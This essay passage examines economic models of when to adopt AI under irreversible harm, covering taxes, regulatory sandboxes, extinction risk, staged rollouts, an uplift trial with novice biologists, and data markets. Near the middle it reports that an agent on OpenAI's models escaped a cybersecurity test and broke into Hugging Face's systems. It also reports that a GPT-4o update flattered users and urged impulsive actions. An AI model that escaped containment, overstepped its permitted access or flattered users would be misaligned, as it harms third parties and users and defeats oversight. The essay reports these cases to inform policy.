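This happens because the damages grow with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. For example, a system that writes better would produce more convincing disinformation. In the earlier example, a sector risks damages of twice its output. In year 30, faster growth multiplies its yearly gain from switching by 3.6, from 0.197 to 0.716, but multiplies the cost of getting stuck by 6.7, from 135.5 to about 908, so the sector should now wait.

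Most of the increase comes from discounting. When damages grow at 2.6% a year and the discount rate is 4%, damages that begin at 1 a year have a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71. When they grow at 3.8%, the present value is 1/0.002, or 500. Growth makes the distant future count for so much that a few years of delay hardly matter compared with the harm of getting stuck. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption in the model falls towards zero.

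The result fails when damages are smaller than what the technology produces. Suppose a disaster would reduce a sector's output by half. Even after the disaster, the new technology would be worth using once it was more than twice as good as the old one. In the calibration, that takes 116 years with slower growth and 39 with faster growth. Being stuck with the new technology is then a temporary problem, and faster growth shortens it, so sectors with small damages should switch sooner when the technology improves faster. They should still hold back at first, to learn whether a disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if people are unsure how large the damages would be, any chance of large damages calls for a longer delay, even if the average is small.

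The result also fails if the damages do not grow with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman found in the working paper that faster growth then always speeds up adoption. They consider growing damages the more natural assumption for generative AI, which is reasonable for disinformation and cyberattacks but less obvious for a harm such as students learning less, since a better chatbot might also be a better tutor.

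The assumption that a stuck sector stays stuck for ever matters just as much. If the sector could return to the old technology after 20 years, with the rest of the calibration unchanged, full adoption would take about 25 years instead of 43 with slower growth, and about 15 years instead of 59 with faster growth. The paradox that faster growth delays adoption disappears, because 20 years of damages are worth nearly the same at either growth rate. Few hard-to-abandon technologies have stayed in use for ever, so both the length of the delay and the paradox depend on an extreme kind of irreversibility.

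### Taxes and the regulatory sandbox

Companies have less reason to wait than society does, because they do not bear all the harm. In the two-period example, suppose a company keeps the whole benefit but bears only 10 of the 40 in harm. Starting now is worth 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 16 to the company and waiting is worth 8, so it will start now, although society would do better to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the new technology can correct this. The right tax equals the part of the expected damages that the company ignores:

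tax = μλη × (δ − γ)N/(ρ − g_N),

where γ (gamma) stands for the damages that fall on the company itself. In one of their illustrations, γ is the square root of δ. A sector that risks damages of 4 times its output then counts only 2. In year 30 of the slower case, its expected private loss is 0.179 and its gain is 0.197, so it switches. The tax would be 0.226, which is more than enough to make it wait. Without any tax, every sector in this illustration would have switched after about 31 years rather than 43.

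The tax rises as the technology improves, because the damages that companies ignore become larger, and falls as people become more confident that no disaster is coming. With the calibrated values, confidence grows fast enough that the tax falls from the start and eventually approaches zero.

The right tax differs between sectors, and setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damages in each. A government might prefer to charge every sector the same amount. This works if the sectors that would do the most harm to society also expect the most harm to themselves, because those sectors then wait the longest. But it can fail badly if they do not. Disinformation might be disastrous for a democracy and still be profitable for the platform that spreads it. A uniform tax would delay the platform, but it would delay an accounting firm even longer if the firm expected slightly more harm to itself.

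Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" for such cases. Sectors where the possible damage to society is below some limit may use the technology freely. The others must wait until a fixed date, by which time people will know more about the danger. (Regulators normally use the term for a scheme that lets companies test products under supervision.) Unlike a uniform tax, the sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt. The working paper shows that if sectors with higher private damages always have lower social damages, the best uniform tax has the same effect as keeping every sector out until a certain date and then letting them all in together. A sandbox can always do at least as well as that. In general, a government would do best to combine a sandbox with a uniform tax.

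The sandbox makes Acemoglu's precautionary regulatory principle more definite by setting an end date and exempting uses that could do little harm. Acemoglu and Lensman compare it to the European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act, which set stricter requirements for "high risk" uses such as running critical infrastructure or managing workers. They also recommend that governments update the rules as they learn more. Updating matters because the model's end date depends on how fast people learn, and a government that kept the restriction after the learning was done would give up the benefits of the restricted uses to preserve an option it no longer needed.

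A sandbox still requires a regulator to know roughly which sectors could do the most damage. Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to assume that regulators have some of this knowledge. But they prove only that some combination of limit and date would be better than no policy. A regulator who sets the limit too low or the date too late could make things worse than they would be with no policy, by keeping out sectors that would have benefited from the technology at little risk.

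### Growth against the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman treat output and damages as interchangeable, so that losing 100 units of output is 100 times as bad as losing one. They acknowledge that this assumption may not suit the risk of human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones studies that risk with a different model, in which the main question is how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already fairly rich.

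In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone. People should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, people should keep using AI until the ratio reaches 10, which is 10% divided by 1%.

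How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing (economists call this log utility), the ratio rises by 1 whenever the natural logarithm of consumption rises by 1, so it goes from 6 to 10 when consumption grows by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance that humanity dies out in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

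If people are more averse to risk, with a coefficient of 2 instead of 1, their wellbeing has an upper limit, however much they consume. The ratio is then 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57, which takes only 4.5 years, and the accumulated risk by then is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at once with either coefficient, because the threshold falls to 10/2 = 5 and the ratio is already 6 today.

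Jones also considers a one-time gamble instead of a yearly risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, people should accept growth of 10% a year only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Even unlimited consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people lived for 200 years on average, the limit with 10% growth would rise to 29%. Lower mortality and the risk of extinction both affect how long people live, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

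In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the only downside of waiting is lost output. Jones's model suggests that this loss matters little if the output would mostly make rich people richer. But if it would include cures for cancer and heart disease, more people would die during the delay, and their deaths would be as irreversible as the harms that critics of AI fear.

Waiting has no option value in Jones's model, because people know the risk from the start and learn nothing by waiting. He notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to the model. A correction in August 2025 said that, because of a coding error, the original analysis had missed cases in which some pause was the best choice.

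### Where the numbers come from

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". Acemoglu and Lensman took more of their inputs from published sources, but their most important input is an opinion. They took AI experts' median estimate of existential risk from a survey, about 10%, and doubled it because they were also interested in lesser harms.

The survey was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which received 738 responses from researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Only 17% of those contacted replied. The 10% figure was the median estimate of the chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI and, as a result, become extinct or permanently and severely disempowered. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. These medians are inconsistent,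 because the chance from all AI advances cannot be lower than the chance from loss of control alone. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that the more specific story may have seemed more believable.

The respondents also disagreed widely. On a related question about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, while 25% gave it no chance. None of these questions was about the disaster in the model, which covers harms such as disinformation and unemployment. Someone could think extinction very unlikely and mass unemployment quite likely, or the reverse, so doubling an estimate for extinction does not give an estimate for mass unemployment.

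With slower growth and the other inputs unchanged, full adoption takes about 43 years if the initial probability is 20%, 32 years if it is 10%, and 24 years if it is 5%. The case for some delay therefore holds across a wide range of values for the initial probability, the most doubtful input, but a government could not use the model to choose between a delay of two decades and one of four.

Nobody measured two of the other inputs, the 50% chance of getting stuck and the damages of one to five times output. The growth advantages come from a consulting firm's forecast that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth. Acemoglu and Lensman use 0.6 and 1.8 because their model breaks down if the new technology grows as fast as the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4%, the model cannot handle advantages of 2 points or more, which make up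 much of the forecast range.

The calibration also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users gain nothing at first. If it began with a 10% lead, 18% of sectors should have switched by year 20 of the slower case, instead of 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge all this and conclude that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values.

The evidence for waiting is therefore theoretical, and one of its main inputs comes from an opinion survey. The theory is still useful because it shows which facts would change the answer. Measuring how often organisations fail to abandon a harmful system, and how long they remain stuck with it, would do more to settle the right pace of adoption than another survey about extinction.

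### What companies have done instead

If we count from 2023, when Acemoglu and Lensman first published the model, the first sector should switch in about 2032 with faster growth and about 2041 with slower growth. Anthropic's revenue from business customers shows that companies did not wait that long.

That does not by itself show that adoption has been too fast. In the model, adoption means a whole sector changes how it produces things. A law firm that pays for a chatbot by the month, and still trains its junior staff to do the same research, has not adopted the technology in this sense. When a use is fully reversible, η is zero, so there is no expected loss from getting stuck, and a company should start as soon as the technology is better than what it has. Surveys that count how many firms use AI cannot separate reversible uses from ones that would be hard to give up.

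Early adoption shows that the calibration describes companies poorly. Even the unregulated firms in the model, which ignore much of the harm to others, wait 9 or 18 years before adopting the technology, because a disaster would cost them at least as much as the technology produces. Real companies evidently expect to gain more at the start, to lose less if something goes wrong, or to be able to stop using the technology. If they expect to lose less only because the harm would fall on other people, Acemoglu and Lensman's case for a tax or a sandbox becomes stronger. If they are right that they could stop, much of the case for delay disappears.

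## Can AI's harms be discovered without wide use?

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay assumes that people learn about AI's dangers equally fast whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, develops the objection that some harms appear only when AI is used.

Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, in which people discover harms through tests, trials or the passage of time, without wide use. The alternative is learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through real use, and wider use speeds up discovery. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without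 releasing a product.

### The value of a partial rollout

In the two-period example from the previous section (a benefit of 10 per period, and a 20% chance of harm of 40 per period), everyone learned by the second period whether the harm was real, even if nobody had used the AI. Under that assumption, waiting was worth 8, and starting a use that nobody could stop was worth 4.

Now suppose that people learn only through use. If they wait, they know no more in the second period than in the first, and the best they can do is start then, for an expected gain of 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. Starting an irreversible use immediately is still worth 4, so waiting is now worse.

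It may be better still to start with only some of the possible users. Let x be the scale of use in the first period, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Gans assumes that if the use is harmful, x is also the probability that people discover the harm by the end of the period. A rollout to half of the possible users therefore has a 50% chance of revealing a harm that exists.

The first period is worth 2x. With probability 0.2x, people then learn that the use is harmful. They do not expand it, but existing users cannot stop, and each unit of use now loses 30 (a benefit of 10 minus a harm of 40). This contributes 0.2x × (−30x) = −6x².

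If nobody discovers any harm, everyone uses the technology in the second period. The probability of getting the benefit this way is 1 − 0.2x, and the probability that the use is harmful but nobody has noticed is 0.2(1 − x). This contributes 10(1 − 0.2x) − 40 × 0.2(1 − x), which simplifies to 2 + 6x. Adding the three parts gives

2 + 8x − 6x².

| Scale in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|
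| Nobody | 2 |
| One third | 4 |
| Two thirds | 4.67 |
| Everybody | 4 |

The best scale for the first period is two thirds of users. If they find no harm, the probability that the technology is harmful falls from 20% to 7.7%, and the rest can join with more confidence. A larger first group would be more likely to discover any harm, but more people would then be stuck with a harmful technology.

If people can stop at any time, the −6x² term disappears and a full rollout is best, with a value of 10. If each user instead has a probability η of being unable to stop, the value is 2 + 8x − 6ηx², and a full rollout is best as long as η is no more than two thirds. In the earlier case, where waiting taught people everything, delay was better once η passed one third. So a society that can learn only by doing should accept a greater risk of lock-in than one that can learn by waiting.

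It should also sometimes try a technology that it expects to do more harm than good. At a 30% chance of harm, a full reversible rollout loses 2 on average in the first period, but people then know whether to continue, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Such a rollout is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. If use is irreversible, the limit falls to about 29%, and the trial should be smaller. At a 28% chance of harm, the best scale is 43% of a full rollout.

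(The formulas printed in Gans's 2024 draft give different answers, namely limits of 67% and 33%, and a best scale of 0.83 in the main example. The figures here come from the payoffs in the same draft. The 67% results from a sign error, and the 33% leaves out the option of never using the technology.)

### When learning speeds up adoption

Gans compares each kind of learning with a situation in which no learning is possible. By his definition, learning speeds up adoption if it makes slightly wider use in the first period more valuable than it would be without learning. He calls people who think the technology is worth using on average optimists, and the rest pessimists. In the example, optimists put the chance of harm below 25%.

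| | People can stop the use | Nobody can stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

When people can stop using AI, learning speeds up adoption only among pessimists who put the chance of harm between 25% and 40%. Optimists would already start at full scale, and learning gives them another reason to do so.

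When nobody can stop the use, learning by doing brings optimists and pessimists closer together. An optimist who would have started with everybody starts with two thirds, and a pessimist who would have refused may agree to a small trial. Gans's model therefore recommends some delay for optimists in the situation that most concerned Acemoglu and Lensman. In the abstract of the published version (2025), which has the same title, Gans says that learning by doing "generally favours" acceleration, and that the case for it is stronger when adoption may be reversible. Economic Policy states that slowing AI down "doesn't make sense" when a harm is hard to assess without deployment, but it makes an exception for irreversible uses, which are much of what the dispute is about.

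Gans treats the two kinds of learning separately, but a society can use both. Suppose that laboratory tests during the first period have a 50% chance of catching the harm, independently of what users notice. The value of an irreversible use at scale x is then 5 + 2x − 3x². The best scale drops from two thirds to one third, and the value at the best scale rises from 4.67 to 5.33. If the tests' chance of catching the harm is at least two thirds, it is best to wait until they are finished. Better tests can therefore justify more delay, because people learn more during it.

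A country can also learn by watching another country use the technology. Waiting is worth 8 to a country whose neighbour adopts an irreversible use at full scale, but only 2 to each country if they all wait. Each would prefer another to go first, and Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning. Watching helps less if the harm depends on local conditions. For example, a country with weak unemployment insurance might learn little about the effects of automation from one where displaced workers keep most of their income.

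### Testing on a small group first

The two-thirds rollout depends on Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make a different assumption. They study beta tests, in which a developer gives a product to a limited number of people and then decides whether to release it more widely. If n people take part, the probability that the test produces useful information is

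(n/κ)^α,

where κ (kappa) is the number of people needed to be certain of it, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, the first participants teach the most. If α is 0.5 and only a full release would make information certain, a test on 1% of the population has a 10% chance of producing it, and a test on 25% has a 50% chance.

Now suppose that testing 5% of the population is enough for certainty. In the running example, such a test is worth 7.8 even if participants can never stop using the product, almost as much as the 8 that waiting was worth under lab learning. So the case for a wide rollout requires both that a harm appears only in use and that small-scale use is a poor guide to large-scale use. The second claim has to be argued separately for each harm.

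Guerreiro and colleagues find that developers skip beta tests too readily, because they bear only a small part of the harm to other people and because, the model assumes, they are more optimistic than the rest of society. When they do test, they involve more people than is best for society, because they ignore much of the harm a test can do.

A tax on actual harm would correct this if everyone agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer does not expect to pay much of it. A tax on expected harm would have to be adjusted to each developer's beliefs, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator either permit a full release or first limit the product to a test group of a certain size, then approve it or order its withdrawal. This policy gives the best possible result in their model, but they judge what is best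 by the regulator's beliefs. A regulator who is wrongly convinced that a product is dangerous would block something useful by following the same policy.

Their treatment of irreversible releases is less helpful. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator just compares expected benefits with expected harms. That suits open-weight models, since giving the file to 5% of people may in practice mean giving it to everyone. It doesn't suit a tool that users come to depend on, because a trial still protects the people who haven't joined, even though it may leave its participants dependent on the tool.

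Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that companies would limit a release to learn about its risks to society. They now point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model for this purpose. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects serious risks from AI but believes that the only way to address them properly is "to ship product and learn". The Anthropic case shows that a developer may choose to hold back, but Guerreiro and colleagues' model predicts that developers hold back less than the public would want.

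### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Some people fear that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Learning by doing would be a terrible way to investigate this, since the evidence might be an epidemic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated it in a laboratory instead.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

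Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measures favoured the chatbots. More people with chatbots succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step. A later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the chatbots gave a modest benefit but did not substantially increase completion of the whole procedure.

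How reassuring this is depends on how likely the trial was to detect a danger that existed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people succeeded that the trial lost much of its power. They calculate that it had roughly a 73% chance of detecting an effect that tripled the odds of success, and a 36% chance of detecting one that doubled them. Gans's formula for updating beliefs turns these figures into probabilities. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that chatbots tripled the odds should have lowered it to about 6% after the trial. For a doubling, the same 20% should have fallen only to about 14%. (Like Gans's model, this ignores the possibility of a false positive.)

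The trial also provides little evidence about unusually able users. If a chatbot enabled one novice in a thousand to succeed, a group of 77 would have had only a 7% chance of including such a person. A million users would include about a thousand of them, though very few would want to make a virus. A larger trial would help, but no affordable trial can rule out a rare effect that matters only because so many people have access to the chatbot.

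Results like these also go out of date. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst that newer systems could do. Participants might have got more out of the same models with better training. Two fifths of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for the chatbot to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success in it would not have shown that a novice could do everything alone.

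Even so, lab learning suits this kind of harm best. A lab can test what one person can do with a tool, and the result hardly depends on how many other people have it. Gans similarly expects lab learning to work where the process under study is the same in the laboratory as outside it, and gives medicines and building codes as examples.

Tests can also do damage themselves. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found involving its models. It traces the incident mainly to a research model kept for internal use, so holding back the model's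 release did not keep outsiders safe.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests. A small number of users had tried it before release, in an experiment comparing it with the existing version, and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update because of the good results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

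OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of wide use, usage data and complaints had revealed the problem that the tests had missed. The company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This episode supports learning by doing less strongly than it seems to, because the harm did not need wide use to exist. A flattering chatbot can mislead a person who is its only user. OpenAI admits that its checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. It has since added such tests. The episode therefore shows that OpenAI's tests missed the harm, but not that every possible test would have missed it.

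The small user experiment is more revealing because it involved real use and still gave a misleading result. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Testing with more users would not have fixed this if OpenAI had still measured only approval.

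OpenAI also did not need to involve every user to discover the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A release to 1% of them would have reached 5 million people, surely enough to produce complaints about flattery within days. Gans's assumption that discovery rises in proportion to use seems far too pessimistic about partial rollouts in a case like this.

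The update was easy to reverse, but restoring the old version could not undo any impulsive decisions that people had already made on the model's advice. In the two-period example, a harm that people can stop still causes a loss of 40 in the period when it goes unnoticed. A short period of wide use may do little damage if the model gives a bad answer about cooking, but serious damage if it gives bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis.

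### Effects that depend on other users

Some harms arise only when many people use a technology and others adapt to it. Gans calls these equilibrium effects, as opposed to direct effects, and argues that lab learning can identify only direct ones.

Job applications show how a small trial can miss the effects of wide use. Suppose that 10,000 people compete for 1,000 interviews, so each has a 10% chance. Researchers give an AI writing assistant to 100 of them, chosen at random, and their chance doubles to 20%. They get 20 interviews instead of 10, and the researchers report a large benefit. But the extra interviews came from the other applicants, whose chance fell to about 9.9%, a drop too small for anyone to notice. Once all 10,000 have the assistant, there are still only 1,000 interviews, so everyone's chance is back to 10%, and employers can no longer tell from a letter who writes well.

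The trial would have measured the direct effect correctly but still been a poor basis for decisions about a general release. An experiment on the customers of one shop in Acemoglu's model would be misleading in the same way.

Short tests can also produce false alarms. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which may at first make students' work harder to assess and so weaken their motivation, but over a longer period give them new and more personal ways to learn. A one-term trial might find only the first effect. Conversely, he suggests that a new social media algorithm could seem harmless in the short term, then change people's behaviour more broadly after its release.

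However, researchers can sometimes find an equilibrium effect without studying a whole country. They could give the writing assistant to every applicant in some cities and to none in others. If people mostly apply for jobs near home, the study would show that interviews did not increase. The test group has to be large enough to include the people who affect one another, which might mean a whole school for a study of cheating or a whole city for a study of job applications. In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself recommends more small-scale experiments to identify harms while people can still limit the damage.

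Unlike a general release, such experiments leave some people without the technology for comparison. If every school in a country gets the same AI tutor in the same year and test scores then fall, researchers will struggle to separate the tutor's effect from those of phones, budgets or a new curriculum. Wide use produces more data, but researchers may not learn more from it about slow harms with many possible causes. Gans's model leaves this out, since in it the widest use always gives the clearest answer.

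Comparing groups of users and running laboratory studies both work poorly for some of the political harms Acemoglu describes. Nobody can divide a national electorate into independent groups, because voters in every region read the same news and choose the same government. A laboratory study can show whether a chatbot changes one person's opinion in an afternoon, but not whether years of such conversations make a country's politics less trusting. Wide use might eventually reveal that effect, but only after it had weakened the institutions that would have to respond. Gans says it is not at all clear whether any learning mechanism can guide policy on AI's tendency to concentrate market and political power, and he excludes this harm from his paper. His argument for acceleration therefore does not cover the cases for which Acemoglu most wanted precaution.

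## What can a theory of harm show before there are data?

When nobody can safely test for a harm, a government may have little to go on except a theory. The easiest way to see how much a theory can establish is to look at a model small enough to work through completely, such as Acemoglu's model of data markets.

### A market with two users

In the earlier example of deleted records, one person's data helped a platform predict another's traits. Acemoglu uses the same model to ask what happens when the platform has to buy the data. Suppose its two users are Anna and Ben, and it wants to predict how much each would pay for a flight.

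As before, the trait and the noise in each person's data have a variance of 1, but the correlation between Anna's trait and Ben's is now 0.9. Information is the fall in the platform's squared error, so 0 means the platform has learned nothing about a person and 1 means it knows the trait exactly.

If only Anna sells, the platform gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 units of information about her and 0.9²/(1 + 1) = 0.405 units about Ben. If both sell, it gets 2/(4 − 0.9²) = 0.627 units about each of them. Ben's own data therefore add only 0.222 units to the 0.405 that the platform can get about him from Anna's data.

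Each unit of information is worth 1 to the platform. Anna values a unit of her privacy at 0.5 and Ben values a unit of his at 3, and neither benefits from what the platform learns about the other. The platform makes each of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Anna sells for 0.25, which just covers her loss of privacy. The platform gets information worth 0.905 and keeps 0.655 after paying her. It doesn't buy Ben's data, because he would want at least 3 × 0.222 = 0.67, and buying from both would leave the platform a profit of only 0.48. But Ben still loses 3 × 0.405 = 1.215, because Anna's data reveal so much about him. The trade therefore leaves society 0.56 worse off overall, and Ben cannot prevent it by refusing to sell.

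Now suppose Ben's privacy is worth 1.2 per unit instead of 3. He sells for 1.2 × 0.222 = 0.27. Anna's price falls to 0.11, because Ben's data now reveal so much about her. This time society gains 0.19.

| | Ben's privacy is worth 3 | Ben's privacy is worth 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sells | Anna | Anna and Ben |
| Platform | +0.66 | +0.88 |
| Anna | 0 | −0.20 |
| Ben | −1.22 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.56 | +0.19 |

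Anna and Ben both lose even when the total is positive. They would be better off if neither sold, but each expects the other to sell, and so has little privacy left to protect.

### What the model establishes

The model shows that a data market can do more harm than good even if every sale is voluntary. This result is enough to refute the assumption that voluntary sales must benefit society, even without empirical evidence.

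The model also shows when the harm occurs. With the other numbers unchanged, society loses once Ben's privacy is worth more than 1.5 per unit. If it is worth 3, society loses only when the correlation between the two traits is above 0.5. We need data to know whether real people's traits are that closely correlated and how much people value their privacy. Acemoglu accepts that if data are as valuable as people in the industry presume, the benefits will outweigh the harms.

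This is enough to justify studying data markets and to show what researchers should measure, but not to justify closing the markets. Closing the market would leave society better off by 0.56 if Ben's privacy is worth 3, but worse off by 0.19 if it is worth 1.2. If these were the only two possibilities, closing it would be worthwhile on average when the chance of the higher value was above about 25%, but a regulator cannot work out that chance from the model.

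A theory can also change how researchers should interpret data they already have. Economists often treat privacy as a minor concern, partly because people in surveys seem willing to pay little for it. Acemoglu replies that this evidence has limited force when one person's data reveal another's. In the example where Ben values his privacy at 1.2 per unit, he sells his data for 0.27, and the platform ends up with 0.627 units of information about him. Dividing the price by the information would suggest that he values his privacy at only 0.42 per unit, about a third of the true figure. If the model is right, low prices for data are poor evidence that people don't value their privacy.

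*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents the full model, which covers many users, and also uses it to compare remedies. In this model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. The paper instead proposes that users share data through an intermediary. In the example with Ben's privacy worth 3, an intermediary that could remove everything Anna's data revealed about Ben, while keeping the information about her, would turn the loss of 0.56 into a gain of 0.25. Whether anyone could do this well with real data is another empirical question.

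### Models as worlds that could exist

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) uses two famous economic models to examine the puzzle of how a made-up market can teach us anything about real ones.

In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know how good their own cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. Quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and any car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer. No buyer will pay p for that, whatever p is, so no cars are sold, even though every sale would have benefited both sides.

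In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, readers scatter two kinds of coin over a board of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. If fewer than, say, a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the reader moves it to the nearest square where at least a third are. Sharply segregated areas usually form, even though the rule doesn't require coins to avoid the other kind altogether.

Sugden argues that both economists implicitly claim that a certain effect occurs in the real world, that a certain cause operates there, and that the cause tends to produce the effect. The model supports only the third claim. He sees a model as an imaginary world that could have been real, much like the world of a realistic novel. In his view, we infer something about actual cities from Schelling's board much as we might infer something about Cleveland from Baltimore and Philadelphia, and the inference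 is stronger when the imaginary city is more credible.

This is a good description of how economists use models, but it is less helpful for deciding which models to believe. Sugden admits he can offer only a few criteria for credibility, and a novel can be convincing even though its events never happened. Different causes can also produce the same effect. Segregation in a real city might come from mild preferences, or from landlords who turn people away or banks that refuse them loans. Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it doesn't show that prejudice was unimportant in Detroit.

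*Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (Sugden, 2009) compares Sugden's account of models with two others. One treats a model as a way to isolate what a single cause can do. The other treats modelling as "conceptual exploration", which contributes to good explanations later but does not itself provide them. Calling Acemoglu's data market only conceptual exploration seems too harsh, because the correlation at the centre of the model plainly exists in some form. Machine learning would hardly work if one person's data were useless for predicting another's.

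A more serious difficulty in applying Sugden's account to AI is that many of Acemoglu's models start with a cause and predict an effect that nobody has yet observed. The models of segregated cities and cheap second-hand cars explained things everyone could already see. Explaining a known effect only requires identifying the right cause, but predicting one also requires being right that nothing else will cancel it. The same model is therefore weaker evidence for a future harm than for the cause of a past one.

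### Mechanism and correlation

Philosophers of medicine have argued about a similar problem for years. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing causation normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism that could account for it. Williamson (2019) defends this thesis in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*.

Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanisms each make up for a weakness in the other. Areas with more storks may have higher birth rates, but without a mechanism we should suspect that something else explains both. A mechanism without a correlation might be real but too weak to matter. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) similarly argue in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* that evidence of mechanisms complements evidence of correlation and is not inferior to it. This contradicts the usual rankings in evidence-based medicine,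 which put statistical trials well above mechanisms.

By the Russo–Williamson standard, nobody has established a harm from AI on the strength of a mechanism alone. This matches Acemoglu's own caveats.

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, objects that good trials can establish a cause without any known mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how general anaesthesia works. Insisting on a mechanism can also be deadly. In the 1840s, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died after childbirth when doctors disinfected their hands. Many of his colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain it.

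Defenders of the thesis have cited Semmelweis as evidence, since doctors accepted his claim only after they had a mechanism. But this shows only what doctors did, and Howick argues that they were wrong to wait. The word "normally" also leaves Williamson room for exceptions. In correspondence with Howick, he argued that a randomised trial can itself supply evidence that some mechanism exists. Howick thinks this is circular, because the trial would then provide both things the thesis says we need.

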